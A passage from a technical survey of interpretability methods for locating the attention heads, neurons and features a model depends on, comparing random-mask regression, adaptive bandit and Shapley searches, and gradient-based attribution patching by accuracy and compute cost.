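The formula for noisy measurements shows why the weaker heads are much harder to find. Ablating L15H13 alone causes a drop of about 28 points, and ablating L16H21 as well adds about 7 more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points, about the spread Bair and colleagues found when they ablated five random heads. With 2 percent of heads ablated per mask, detecting a 28-point effect takes at least 33 masks, while detecting a 7-point effect takes at least 450. A hundred masks are therefore enough to find the strongest head but not to find the others reliably.

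With 100 masks and a 2 percent share, each head is also in only two masks. Any given head has nearly a one in five chance of being in exactly the same two masks as some other head, and no regression can then separate their effects.

Single ablations are also an imperfect standard. The greedy search and the single ablations share only three of their five GSM8K heads, and ablating the greedy search's five does more damage. One likely reason is that a head's effect depends on which others have already been ablated. The Lasso can't correct for this with so few masks, because there is only about a 4 percent chance that at least one of the 100 masks ablates both heads in a given pair. Two heads that back each other up would therefore look almost the same in the Lasso results as in single ablations.

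How much the low recall matters depends on the goal. Finding the strongest heads is enough to show that a skill depends heavily on a few heads. But if the search is supposed to find every component the skill depends on, missing half or more of them is a serious failure.

### Predicting the effects of larger ablations

Shah and colleagues had already fitted linear models to random ablations on a much larger scale in 2024. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), instead aims to predict the effect of ablating untested sets of components. Each test zeroes a random subset of the components and records how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. COAR then fits one coefficient per component, separately for each input. The basic version minimizes squared prediction error without the Lasso's penalty.

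To check the coefficients, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets and compared the measured scores with the predicted ones:

| Model | Components | Masks | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10 percent | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5 percent | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5 percent | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5 percent | 0.66 |

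The components are convolution filters in the image models and rows of weight matrices in the language models, except in Phi-2, where each component is a block of ten rows. The largest experiment used 200,000 masks for a vision transformer with 82,944 components.

These correlations are good evidence that additivity is a useful approximation for random sets of this size, at least in some models. Every experiment in the table used more masks than components, so the results do not show that random masks need fewer runs than one-at-a-time tests. But in a smaller experiment with only 20,000 masks for ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, COAR still predicted group effects better than single ablations did. With the full 100,000 masks, its correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the sum of the single effects. This comparison somewhat favors COAR, because the test sets resemble the masks it learned from.

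The share of components ablated changes the result. For GPT-2, coefficients fitted with 2.5 percent of components ablated had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects of ablating 1 percent and 0.83 with the effects of ablating 5 percent. For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues found that coefficients fitted at 5 percent better predicted the effects of small ablations, while those fitted at 10 percent better predicted the effects of large ones. A component's coefficient is therefore its average effect when a particular share of the other components is ablated, and it may change with that share.

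Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to ten models that answer questions about images in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. To find which heads carry information from the image to the text, they substituted an average for the image information that a head receives and left the rest of its input unchanged. Single ablations revealed little. In 80 percent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in the score. But a linear model fitted to group ablations explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average in every model, so the heads' contributions were measurable even though the model could easily do without any one of them.

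Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking by ablating all the heads and restoring them in order of their coefficients. They needed fewer heads to recover 80 percent of the score than when they ranked heads by single ablations. They had to ablate many more heads to remove 80 percent of the score from the intact model than they had to restore to recover it, which suggests that the models have redundant heads. This is probably the clearest evidence that group ablations can reveal contributions that single ablations miss.

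Fitting new coefficients for every input takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses this for the related problem of finding which parts of a model's input its output depends on. The method uses a small number of random ablations on each of many examples to train one function that estimates each part's score from the model's attention, so a new example needs no ablations. Kramár and colleagues instead use random subsets to look for components that a gradient estimate has missed.

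### How many components should each mask ablate?

The best share depends on how often each component appears, how much damage a mask does to the rest of the model, and how well additivity holds at that level of damage. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B that many skills depend on. Ablating either L1H29 or L1H31 alone reduces GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 percent to about 1 percent, so a mask that contains either head gives almost no information about the others in it. The table gives expected numbers for 100 masks over 1,024 heads.

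| Share ablated | Heads per mask | Masks containing each head | Heads that purely random masks never ablate | Masks spoiled by L1H29 or L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | 1 | 375 | 2 |
| 2 percent | 20 | 2 | 136 | 4 |
| 5 percent | 51 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 102 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| 50 percent | 512 | 50 | 0 | 75 |

Factorial designs ablate 50 percent of the heads, and at that share these two heads alone would spoil three quarters of the masks. At 1 percent they would spoil very few, but each head would appear in only one mask, so the regression couldn't separate its effect from those of the other nine heads in that mask. Bair and colleagues tried shares up to 10 percent and settled on 1 to 5 percent for every model and task. It would also make sense to find the universal heads first and leave them out of all later masks.

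In theory, a smaller share does not always require more masks. Abdalla (2021), in *Robust Sparse Recovery with Sparse Bernoulli matrices via Expanders*, proves that the number needed stays on the order of k × ln(N/k) until the share falls below a certain limit, and then must grow. Earlier results had suggested, too pessimistically, that a 2 percent share could require at least 50 times as many masks as a dense design. With noisy measurements, Wang and colleagues find three regimes, in which reducing the share has no effect, a small effect or a dramatic effect on the number of tests needed.

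How much ablation a model can tolerate also depends on its architecture. Shah and colleagues found that ablating 15 percent of components greatly reduced the accuracy of their two convolutional networks but not that of their vision transformer. On ResNet-18, they also tried halving the components' activations instead of setting them to zero. The model's outputs then stayed close to normal even when a mask affected 30 percent of the components, and the coefficients still predicted the effects of full ablation. Halving might also allow much denser masks in language models, but they tested it only on ResNet-18.

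In the million-feature example, ablating 2 percent of the features means ablating 20,000 at once. Only about six of them would be active on a given token, and 33 percent of masks would contain at least one of the 20 important features. These numbers look manageable, but the experiments described here covered fewer than 100,000 components, and the largest ones used more masks than components.

### Rankings and small effects

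*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the method of Bair and colleagues to rank attention heads, without relying on the coefficients as measurements. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied how one copy of Qwen3-4B can pass information to another through its cache, the stored results that attention heads reuse for later tokens. To decide which parts of the cache matter, they ranked the model's 1,152 heads using 200 masks, each ablating about 5 percent of the heads. They call the additive model "a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that attention heads act independently."

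They then summed the coefficients of the heads that share each part of the cache and kept only the highest-ranked of its 288 parts. The receiving copy could also see the question. Keeping the top 50 parts gave 87.6 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 60.5 percent for a random 50. When they kept only ten parts, the ranking made no difference (88.3 against 88.4 percent). Chen and colleagues warn that many of the lower coefficients are zero or nearly zero, so the order of those heads is partly arbitrary. They also note that removing parts of the cache is a different intervention from ablating heads. The ranking was useful for choosing 50 parts, but that doesn't validate the individual coefficients.

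In October 2026, two members of the original team went back to testing every head separately. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal improves a model. They ablated each head alone, chose the ten whose removal helped most, and tested every combination of two or three of them, which added 165 tests. On new problems, removing the selected combinations raised accuracy for all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was on arithmetic in the model SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent, but most gains were under 3 points.

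Nguyen and colleagues describe their search as deliberately simple and do not say that the Lasso failed. Still, random masks are poorly suited to detecting effects this small. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so their search takes 837 evaluations. If each mask ablated 2 percent of the heads, with the same 6 points of noise as before, reliably detecting a head whose removal adds 2 points would take at least 5,000 masks. Much of that noise comes from the other heads in the mask, and ablating one head at a time avoids that part.

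## How should the next test depend on the results so far?

One-at-a-time sweeps and random masks use about the same number of forward passes on every component, even though a few prompts are often enough to show that a component does not matter. An adaptive design can drop such components early and use the saved passes on the ones that are harder to judge. Binary splitting already adapts, but it assumes each result is reliable. When results are noisy, the experimenter also has to decide how many prompts to run before acting on a result.

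### Dropping the weaker half

Successive halving is one of the simplest adaptive methods for noisy tests. Suppose we want to find the two strongest of 16 components. Ablating component 7 lowers the score by 3 on average, component 12 by 2 and component 3 by 1, and the other 13 have no effect. A component's measured effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2. In each round, we test the remaining components on new prompts, average each component's results so far and drop the half with the smallest average effects.

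| Round | Components | New prompts each | Passes | Prompts each so far | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 12 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 28 | 0.38 |

The total is 192 passes, plus 28 runs of the intact model that all the components share. If the errors are independent, halving returns the wrong pair about 8 percent of the time. Splitting the same 192 passes equally would give each component 12 prompts and return the wrong pair about 14 percent of the time.

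About half of halving's errors happen in the first round, which has a 4 percent chance of dropping component 12 after only four prompts. Later rounds can't recover it, so it makes sense to keep more than half of the components at first.

In the million-feature example, we could test every feature on four prompt pairs, keep the top 1 percent, and test those 10,000 on the other 60 pairs. That takes 4.6 million passes instead of 64 million, but it is still about 200 times as many as binary splitting takes, because every feature is tested individually at least once. An experimenter can combine the two methods by using binary splitting and varying the number of prompt pairs per group test. If three quarters of binary splitting's 351 tests gave a clear result after eight pairs and the rest needed all 64, the total would fall from 22,464 passes to about 7,700.

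### Components as slot machines

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each component is a machine, or arm, and each test of it is a pull. The goal here is to identify the k arms with the highest averages, rather than to maximize total winnings as a gambler usually would. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, argue that tests should go to the candidates near the boundary of the top k, since the others don't need precise estimates.

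Confidence intervals show which candidates those are. After n prompts, a component's interval is roughly its average effect plus or minus 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of its effect across prompts. The search can stop when the intervals of the current top k components all lie above those of the rest. With σ = 2, separating two components takes about 16 prompts each if their effects differ by 2, and about 256 each if they differ by 0.5.

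A near tie could therefore use up all the available tests, so practical methods accept a small error ε. *SHAP@k* (2023), which ranks a model's inputs, guarantees with a chosen probability that no input in the returned set is more than ε below the true k-th highest value, and that no input left out is more than ε above it. In each round, the method samples the pair of inputs, one inside the current top k and one outside it, whose confidence intervals overlap most. A search for the components that drive a behavior could instead compare each component's interval with the threshold, so the experimenter would not have to guess k.

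Testing rival components on the same prompts also helps. Kolpaczki and colleagues stress that correlated measurements are valuable for finding the top k, even though they don't improve the individual estimates. If two components' measured effects have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the variance of their difference is one fifth of what it would be with independent prompts.

Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, used bandits for the opposite goal, which is to find units that a model can lose with little damage. Each pull measures the loss with and without one candidate on the same batch and converts the difference into a reward, which is higher when the damage is lower. One version of the method, UCB (upper confidence bound), next tests the candidate with the highest value of

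average reward + 1.5 × √(ln(all tests so far) / tests of this candidate)

The second term is large for candidates with few tests, so the search returns to candidates whose estimates may be wrong. The other version, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each candidate's current distribution and tests the candidate with the highest draw.

Ameen and Vadera removed 14 of GPT-2's 144 heads one at a time, using 32 paired tests to choose each one. Perplexity rose by 1.3 percent with UCB, 2.1 percent with Thompson sampling, and 4.7 percent with a greedy search, which picks the best-looking candidate without this kind of retesting. But only 11 of the 28 comparisons with greedy search that the paper highlights had a p-value below 0.05, and only six remained significant after a correction for all 116 tests. In an image model where every method had 896 paired tests, accuracy fell by 2.05 points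 with Thompson sampling and by 3.02 points with both UCB and greedy search. The language-model searches started from at most 48 candidates with small weights. That is reasonable for finding removable heads, but a search for heads the model depends on would need a wider pool.

### Averaging over orders of removal

A bandit search needs a definition of the effect it is estimating. If that is the effect of ablating one component in an intact model, the search will miss backups however well it allocates its prompts. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages a component's effect over every order in which the experimenter could remove all the components. For the backup pair from the earlier examples, there are two orders:

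| Order of removal | Drop when A goes | Drop when B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 4 |
| B, then A | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The two values add up to 5, the cost of removing both, and Shapley values always divide the total effect in this way. For N components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S) − f(S ∪ {i}) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before i. The Shapley values equal the main effects from a full factorial design when there are two components, but they can differ when there are more. For example, if damage occurs only when four components are all missing, each of the four has a Shapley value of one quarter of the joint effect but a main effect of one eighth.

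An exact calculation needs the score for every subset. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated these values for two image networks, Inception-v3 with 17,216 filters and the smaller SqueezeNet with 2,976. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average. Their method has three parts:

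1. Put the filters in a random order, remove them one by one and record the change in performance at each step.
2. Stop when performance falls below a set level, and count the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero.
3. Keep a confidence interval for each filter, and in later orders measure only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. Finish when no such filters remain.

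The second step, truncation, cut computation about tenfold, because removing around 10 percent of Inception-v3's filters at random broke the network. The third step cut it about tenfold again. On SqueezeNet, the third step needed 8.7 percent as many samples as measuring every filter to the same precision.

The formula for the intervals partly explains the second saving. Ghorbani and Zou used a bound in which part of the margin of error is about 8.6/t after t samples. Reducing that part to their tolerance of 0.0001 takes about 86,000 samples. For a filter whose value is 0.001 from the cutoff, that part only has to shrink to 0.001 to stop reaching the cutoff, which takes about 8,600 samples.

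These savings are relative to ordinary Shapley sampling, which takes a very large number of forward passes. For Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million, each on a batch of 128 images. But they also report using 3,000 orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, which would come to about 4.5 million passes. Even 4.5 million is about 260 times the number needed to ablate each filter once on a batch of the same size.

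The extra computation produced a useful ranking. Removing the top ten filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. For four image classes, removing the filters with the highest class-specific Shapley values hurt performance on that class more than removing the filters with the largest single-ablation effects. In a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from faces, removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.

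Shapley values are less sensitive to backups in a fragile network. If performance collapses after 10 percent of the filters are removed, a filter's measured contributions all come from the first tenth of each removal order, where on average only 5 percent of the other filters are missing. Averaged over those positions, the backup pair's effects would be 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the same as with random masks that ablate 5 percent of components.

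Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the method to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model. They wanted to find heads that harm performance in a particular language, so they stopped sampling a head once its interval was entirely positive. They also stopped removing heads in each order once half were gone. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they used 512 examples per language and identified four to nine harmful heads for each of 15 languages. Removing these heads significantly improved accuracy on separate test data in 12 languages, with the largest gain in Chinese, from 73.5 to 77.2 percent. One head helped with Swahili but hurt the other 14 languages.

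*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar estimator to help an image network learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. After each task, the method freezes the filters with the highest values. On ImageNet divided into ten tasks, it reached 41.3 percent accuracy, compared with 38.4 percent for the best rival that stores no old images. However, the paper's comparison of computation lists the new method's accuracy as 39.4 percent. The method used about 1.24 times as much computation as that rival, and Vahedifar and colleagues identify the computation needed to estimate the values as its main practical limitation.

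### Choosing the most informative group

Bayesian experimental design applies the same adaptive idea to group tests. The experimenter keeps a probability for each possible answer and chooses the group whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. If a yes-or-no test is wrong with probability ρ, its expected information is

h(probability of a positive result) − h(ρ)

where h is the entropy function from the discussion of noisy group tests. Suppose earlier results give four features probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of being load-bearing, independently of one another, and 10 percent of tests are wrong:

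| Features ablated | Chance that at least one is load-bearing | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 0.51 |
| 2 | 20 percent | 0.36 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 35 percent | 0.49 |
| all four | 74 percent | 0.42 |

Of these four options, testing feature 1 alone is the most informative. Testing the other three features together is nearly as good, and much better than testing feature 2 alone. A negative result for the group would still leave about a 6 percent chance, down from 35 percent, that it contains a load-bearing feature, so a later test could correct a false negative.

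Hellsten and colleagues choose their groups of inputs in this way. With D inputs there are 2^D possible answers, too many to track, so they keep a weighted sample of guesses, each a possible set of all the inputs that matter. After each test, they give more weight to the guesses that fit the result. To build the next group, they keep adding the input that most increases the expected information, then remove inputs as long as doing so increases it further. They stop testing when every input's probability of mattering is close to 0 or 1.

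On synthetic functions, the method found every important input in all ten runs, using 39 to 112 tests. Of 1,180 unimportant inputs, it wrongly selected six, each in only one run. It did less well when many inputs seemed to matter. On a car-design problem with 124 inputs, the testing phase lasted 300 evaluations, more than two per input. With a million features, choosing each group would probably also take a lot of computation, because each step compares all the features that could be added to the group.

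*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a simpler way to adapt the groups in a search for attention heads. The method gives each head a score that determines how likely it is to join a test set, and uses gradients to raise the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, to cover many heads quickly, and shrink in steps until the results are informative about individual heads.

### Repeated looks at the same prompts

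An adaptive search involves many decisions, and each one can be wrong. If an experimenter tests an irrelevant component at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches of prompts and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 percent. Testing a million irrelevant features once each at that level would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Reusing prompts makes false alarms harder to notice, because a component that looks strong on 64 prompts by chance will look strong every time the search returns to them.

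In a splitting search, repeated decisions also increase the risk of missing a component, because it has to pass every test on the way down. Sovrano and colleagues used the first error limit in the table for their MechaRule experiments, but their guarantee requires the third. The second is a compromise between them. All three limits are for a layer of 1,536 coordinates, with up to 64 prompts in each of two sets.

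| What the 5 percent error covers | Error allowed per test | Most flips in either set that still allow a discard | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| each test separately | 5 percent | 6 | no overall limit of 5 percent |
| the 12 tests from the whole layer to one coordinate | 0.42 percent | 4 | at most 5 percent for each strong coordinate |
| all 3,071 possible groups | 0.0016 percent | 0 | at most 5 percent of losing any strong coordinate |

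The compromise seems sensible because it limits the expected share of misses while still letting the search discard many groups. Both of the stricter limits remain valid when prompts are reused, since error probabilities can be added up even when the tests are related. Both still require representative prompts and strong coordinates that remain detectable within their groups.

Retesting the selected features on new prompts is the best protection against false alarms. Suppose a search of a million features returns 220. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, the retest has to correct for only 220 comparisons, so an effect must be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Correcting for all million features would raise that threshold to about 5.3. The new prompts also give a less biased estimate of each effect, because the search tends to select features whose effects it has overestimated.

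The published searches only partly follow this practice. Sovrano and colleagues use held-out data to score the rules that predict when a coordinate matters, but not to check the search itself. Ghorbani and Zou removed their top filters and measured the damage on 25,000 images they had not used in the search, and Held and Yang also used separate test data. These last two checks show that the selected set matters as a whole, but some of its members could still be false alarms.

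### Waiting for results

The next round of an adaptive search can't begin until the current one ends. In the million-feature example, binary splitting needs at least 17 rounds, while COMP runs all its tests at once. With a hundred machines that each run a hundred passes a second, COMP's 48,000 passes would take about five seconds and binary splitting's 22,464 about two. But if starting a round takes a minute, binary splitting needs more than 17 minutes and COMP just over one. The better choice depends on both the number of passes and the delay between rounds.

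Many adaptive methods can run part of their work in parallel. The greedy search that Bair and colleagues describe needs one round for each head it selects, but all the ablations within a round can run at the same time. Hellsten and colleagues select several informative groups per round and stop when the next group would add too little information. Ghorbani and Zou gave each of 100 machines its own order of removal, while a central process shared the updated estimates and intervals. The Inception-v3 search still took 21 hours.

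A little adaptation can be enough. COMP followed by single tests takes only two rounds, but it needs about 266 more tests than binary splitting. When each round has a long delay, the extra tests are probably worth running, especially if the second round uses new prompts and so also serves as the check for false alarms.

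## When is a gradient estimate the cheaper screen?

Each test in the designs so far returns one number, the model's score after a particular ablation. Gradient methods estimate the effect of ablating each component from a handful of passes, without ablating any of them. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, but producing them takes so little compute that an experimenter has enough left to check many of them.

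### One slope for every component

Training a neural network relies on the backward pass, a calculation that works back from the output to find how fast a score changes as each internal number changes. It takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass and gives the slopes for all components at once. Attribution patching uses these slopes to approximate activation patching. If component c has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupt one,

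estimated effect of c = (a − a′) × (slope of the score with respect to a in the clean run)

Suppose a feature has strength 4 after "The teacher" and 1 after "The teachers", and the score rises by 0.5 per unit of that feature. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. For a component that outputs many numbers, such as an attention head, the estimate is the sum of these products across its outputs. According to Kramár and colleagues, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are.

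In the million-feature example, 64 pairs take 128 forward and 64 backward passes, about as much computation as 256 forward passes. The counting bound of 21,632 for yes-or-no tests does not apply here, because one backward pass returns a million numbers instead of one bit. Checking a shortlist of 220 features takes another 14,080 passes, so checking accounts for nearly all of the search's computation.

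The estimate extrapolates linearly from the clean activation, so it fails when the score curves between a and a′. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two tokens, and the correct one receives w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z measures how much better that token matches the head's query. The weight contributes 3w to the score. In the clean run, z is 8 and w is 0.9997. Patching some component lowers z to −2 and w to 0.1192, so the true effect is 3 × (0.9997 − 0.1192) = 2.64. But the curve is nearly flat at z = 8, with a slope of 3w(1 − w) = 0.001. Since z falls by 10, the estimated effect is only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which ranks an important component among the irrelevant ones.

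### The cost of verification

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several kinds of group ablation. They assumed that an experimenter would use one of these methods to rank the components, then ablate them one at a time from the top. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to ablate all K components with the largest true effects, including the passes that produced the ranking.

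Suppose the five strongest components come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th and 60th in the ranking. Checking components in ranked order, with one pass each, finds the first four in five passes but takes 60 to find all five. One strong component ranked far too low can therefore multiply the number of passes, whereas each false alarm adds only one.

The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either MLP neurons or the parts of attention heads, including the queries and keys that a head compares to decide where to attend. Some experiments used a single prompt pair, such as one that asks for the country of Barcelona and then of Beijing, and others used 100 or 120 pairs. The rivals to the gradient estimate were:

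- **Random subsets.** Ablate each component with a probability of 1 or 3 percent, and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average of those that don't. Larger probabilities consistently did worse.
- **Blocks.** Divide the components at random into groups of 2 to 250, ablate each group, and then test the members of the groups with the largest effects first.
- **Hierarchical groups.** Nest groups inside larger ones, splitting each into three, and always open the group with the largest effect next.

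The hierarchical search resembles MechaRule's but never discards a group. It moves weak groups to the back of the queue, so two components whose effects cancel delay the search but stay in it. If every subgroup needs its own test, splitting groups into three finds one component in a million in about 38 tests, compared with 40 for splitting in half.

All three methods beat testing the components in random order, and the gradient estimates beat all three. The gradient estimates did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text, so their success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues also measured the compute needed to find only 90 percent of the top components, which showed that the gradient estimates missed only a small minority of them.

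The comparison favors gradients in one respect, because it defines a component's true effect as the effect of ablating it in an otherwise intact model, which is what the gradient approximates. Ablating random subsets measures a component's effect while a few others are also missing, and any difference between that effect and the single-ablation effect is counted as error.

### Two kinds of miss and their fixes

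Kramár and colleagues traced many of the misses to saturated attention, as in the example. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the slope only for the rest of the network. In the example, the weight falls by 0.88 and the slope with respect to the weight is 3, which gives the correct effect of 2.64. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

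Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose effects partly cancel. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0, and the component appears to have no effect.

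The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, and blocking any other gives 0. The combined estimate is 5/10 = 0.5, which is half the true effect but enough to move the component well up the ranking.

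Of the three largest misses that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as this explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues call the version with both fixes AtP\* and recommend it for single prompt pairs. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so it matters less in an average over many pairs. For such averages, they recommend only the attention fix for heads and the plain estimate for neurons.

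### A limit on what the gradient missed

To look for misses, Kramár and colleagues add a diagnostic that ablates random subsets of the components that the gradient rejected. For each component, let d be the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of subsets of each kind, and s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations of their effects. To test whether the component's true effect could be as large as θ, they calculate

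t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

This is Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages when the variances may differ. A large t means that an effect of θ or more is implausible. The diagnostic reports the smallest θ that it can rule out for every rejected component.

Suppose we run 2,000 subsets, each containing 3 percent of the rejected components, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each component is in about 60 subsets, so the standard error of d is about 0.066. If the largest |d| is 0.10, we can be 99 percent confident that no rejected component has an effect above 0.26. With a million rejected features, however, the largest |d| would be about five standard errors by chance alone, which would raise the limit to about 0.48. Halving that limit would take four times as many subsets.

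The diagnostic takes little compute when there are many prompt pairs, because each subset can be run on just one pair, and different subsets can use different pairs. The 2,000 subsets then need 2,000 patched passes in total, rather than 2,000 for each of the 64 pairs.

The test assumes that subset effects are roughly normal and that the components' effects add up. If each subset includes a share p of the components and interactions occur only in pairs, Kramár and colleagues prove that

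expected value of d = effect of the component + p × (sum of its interactions with the others)

At p = 3 percent, interactions that total −33 would cancel an effect of 1. That is an average of only −0.033 with each of a thousand other components. In the backup pair, B has no effect alone and an interaction of 4 with A, so its expected d is 0.12. The diagnostic's upper bound of 0.26 on the effect of any single rejected component could be correct even though ablating A and B together has an effect of 5.

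### Better slopes

Many later methods score the connections (edges) between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the slope at the receiving component's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this underestimates important edges where the score is locally flat. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG for large-scale analysis because it still scores all components at once. In the attention example, averaging the slopes at z = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimate of 2.68, close to the true value of 2.64.

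In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits. They built circuits of ten sizes from each method's highest-scoring edges, patched everything outside each circuit, and measured how closely the patched model's score matched the full model's. The first three columns below show the average gap over all sizes, where 0 is perfect. They also trained a model with a known circuit. The last column gives the chance that a method ranks a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it, so higher is better.

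| Method | GPT-2, name completion | Qwen-2.5, name completion | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

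Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but far worse than its approximations elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it scores each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The gradient methods also score edges separately, so the smaller number of examples may be the more important reason. If so, a fast, rough estimate on many prompts can be more useful than an exact measurement on a few.

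EAP-IG with averaging between inputs had the best results overall. Arora and colleagues later found that relevance patching (RelP) was the best gradient method on the same benchmark. RelP keeps the forward pass unchanged but treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear in the backward pass, for example by holding attention weights fixed. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in their experiments. RelP also produced the 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement. *RelP* (2025) reports that the method also matches activation patching more closely than the plain estimate does, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

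However, if RelP holds attention weights fixed, it gives an estimate of exactly zero for any component that acts only by changing where a head attends. In the attention example, that is even worse than the plain estimate.

### Correcting the estimates

Adding the curvature of the score can improve a straight-line estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the network's later response to the change, so a correction must account for the whole downstream network. They calculate the curvature either once, at the starting activation, or at five steps along the way to the patched one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

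| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for name completion in the larger model but hardly helps with facts, where the errors remain around half the range. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, and they treat a score above 0.3 as a warning. In GPT-2, one head had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th by the plain estimate. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged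 40 percent of all components, and most of those warnings were false.

The attention example gets a reliability score of about 5, which is a clear warning. But the one-step correction raises the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.06, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point, while using five steps raises it to 2.85.

These calculations also require much of the computation that the original estimate avoided. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes for the one-step correction of a single component. Ablating that component takes one forward pass and measures its effect exactly. Ablation seems the better choice for an experimenter who just wants to know which components matter.

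Zhang and Wang's next method, with Minxing Zheng, does use exact ablations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, many components' estimates are wrong in the same direction. For each layer, their method follows these steps:

1. Rank the neurons by estimated effect and ablate a small sample drawn evenly from all parts of the ranking.
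2. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates of all the neurons that remain untested.
3. Spend the rest of the 256 ablations on the neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact results for those.

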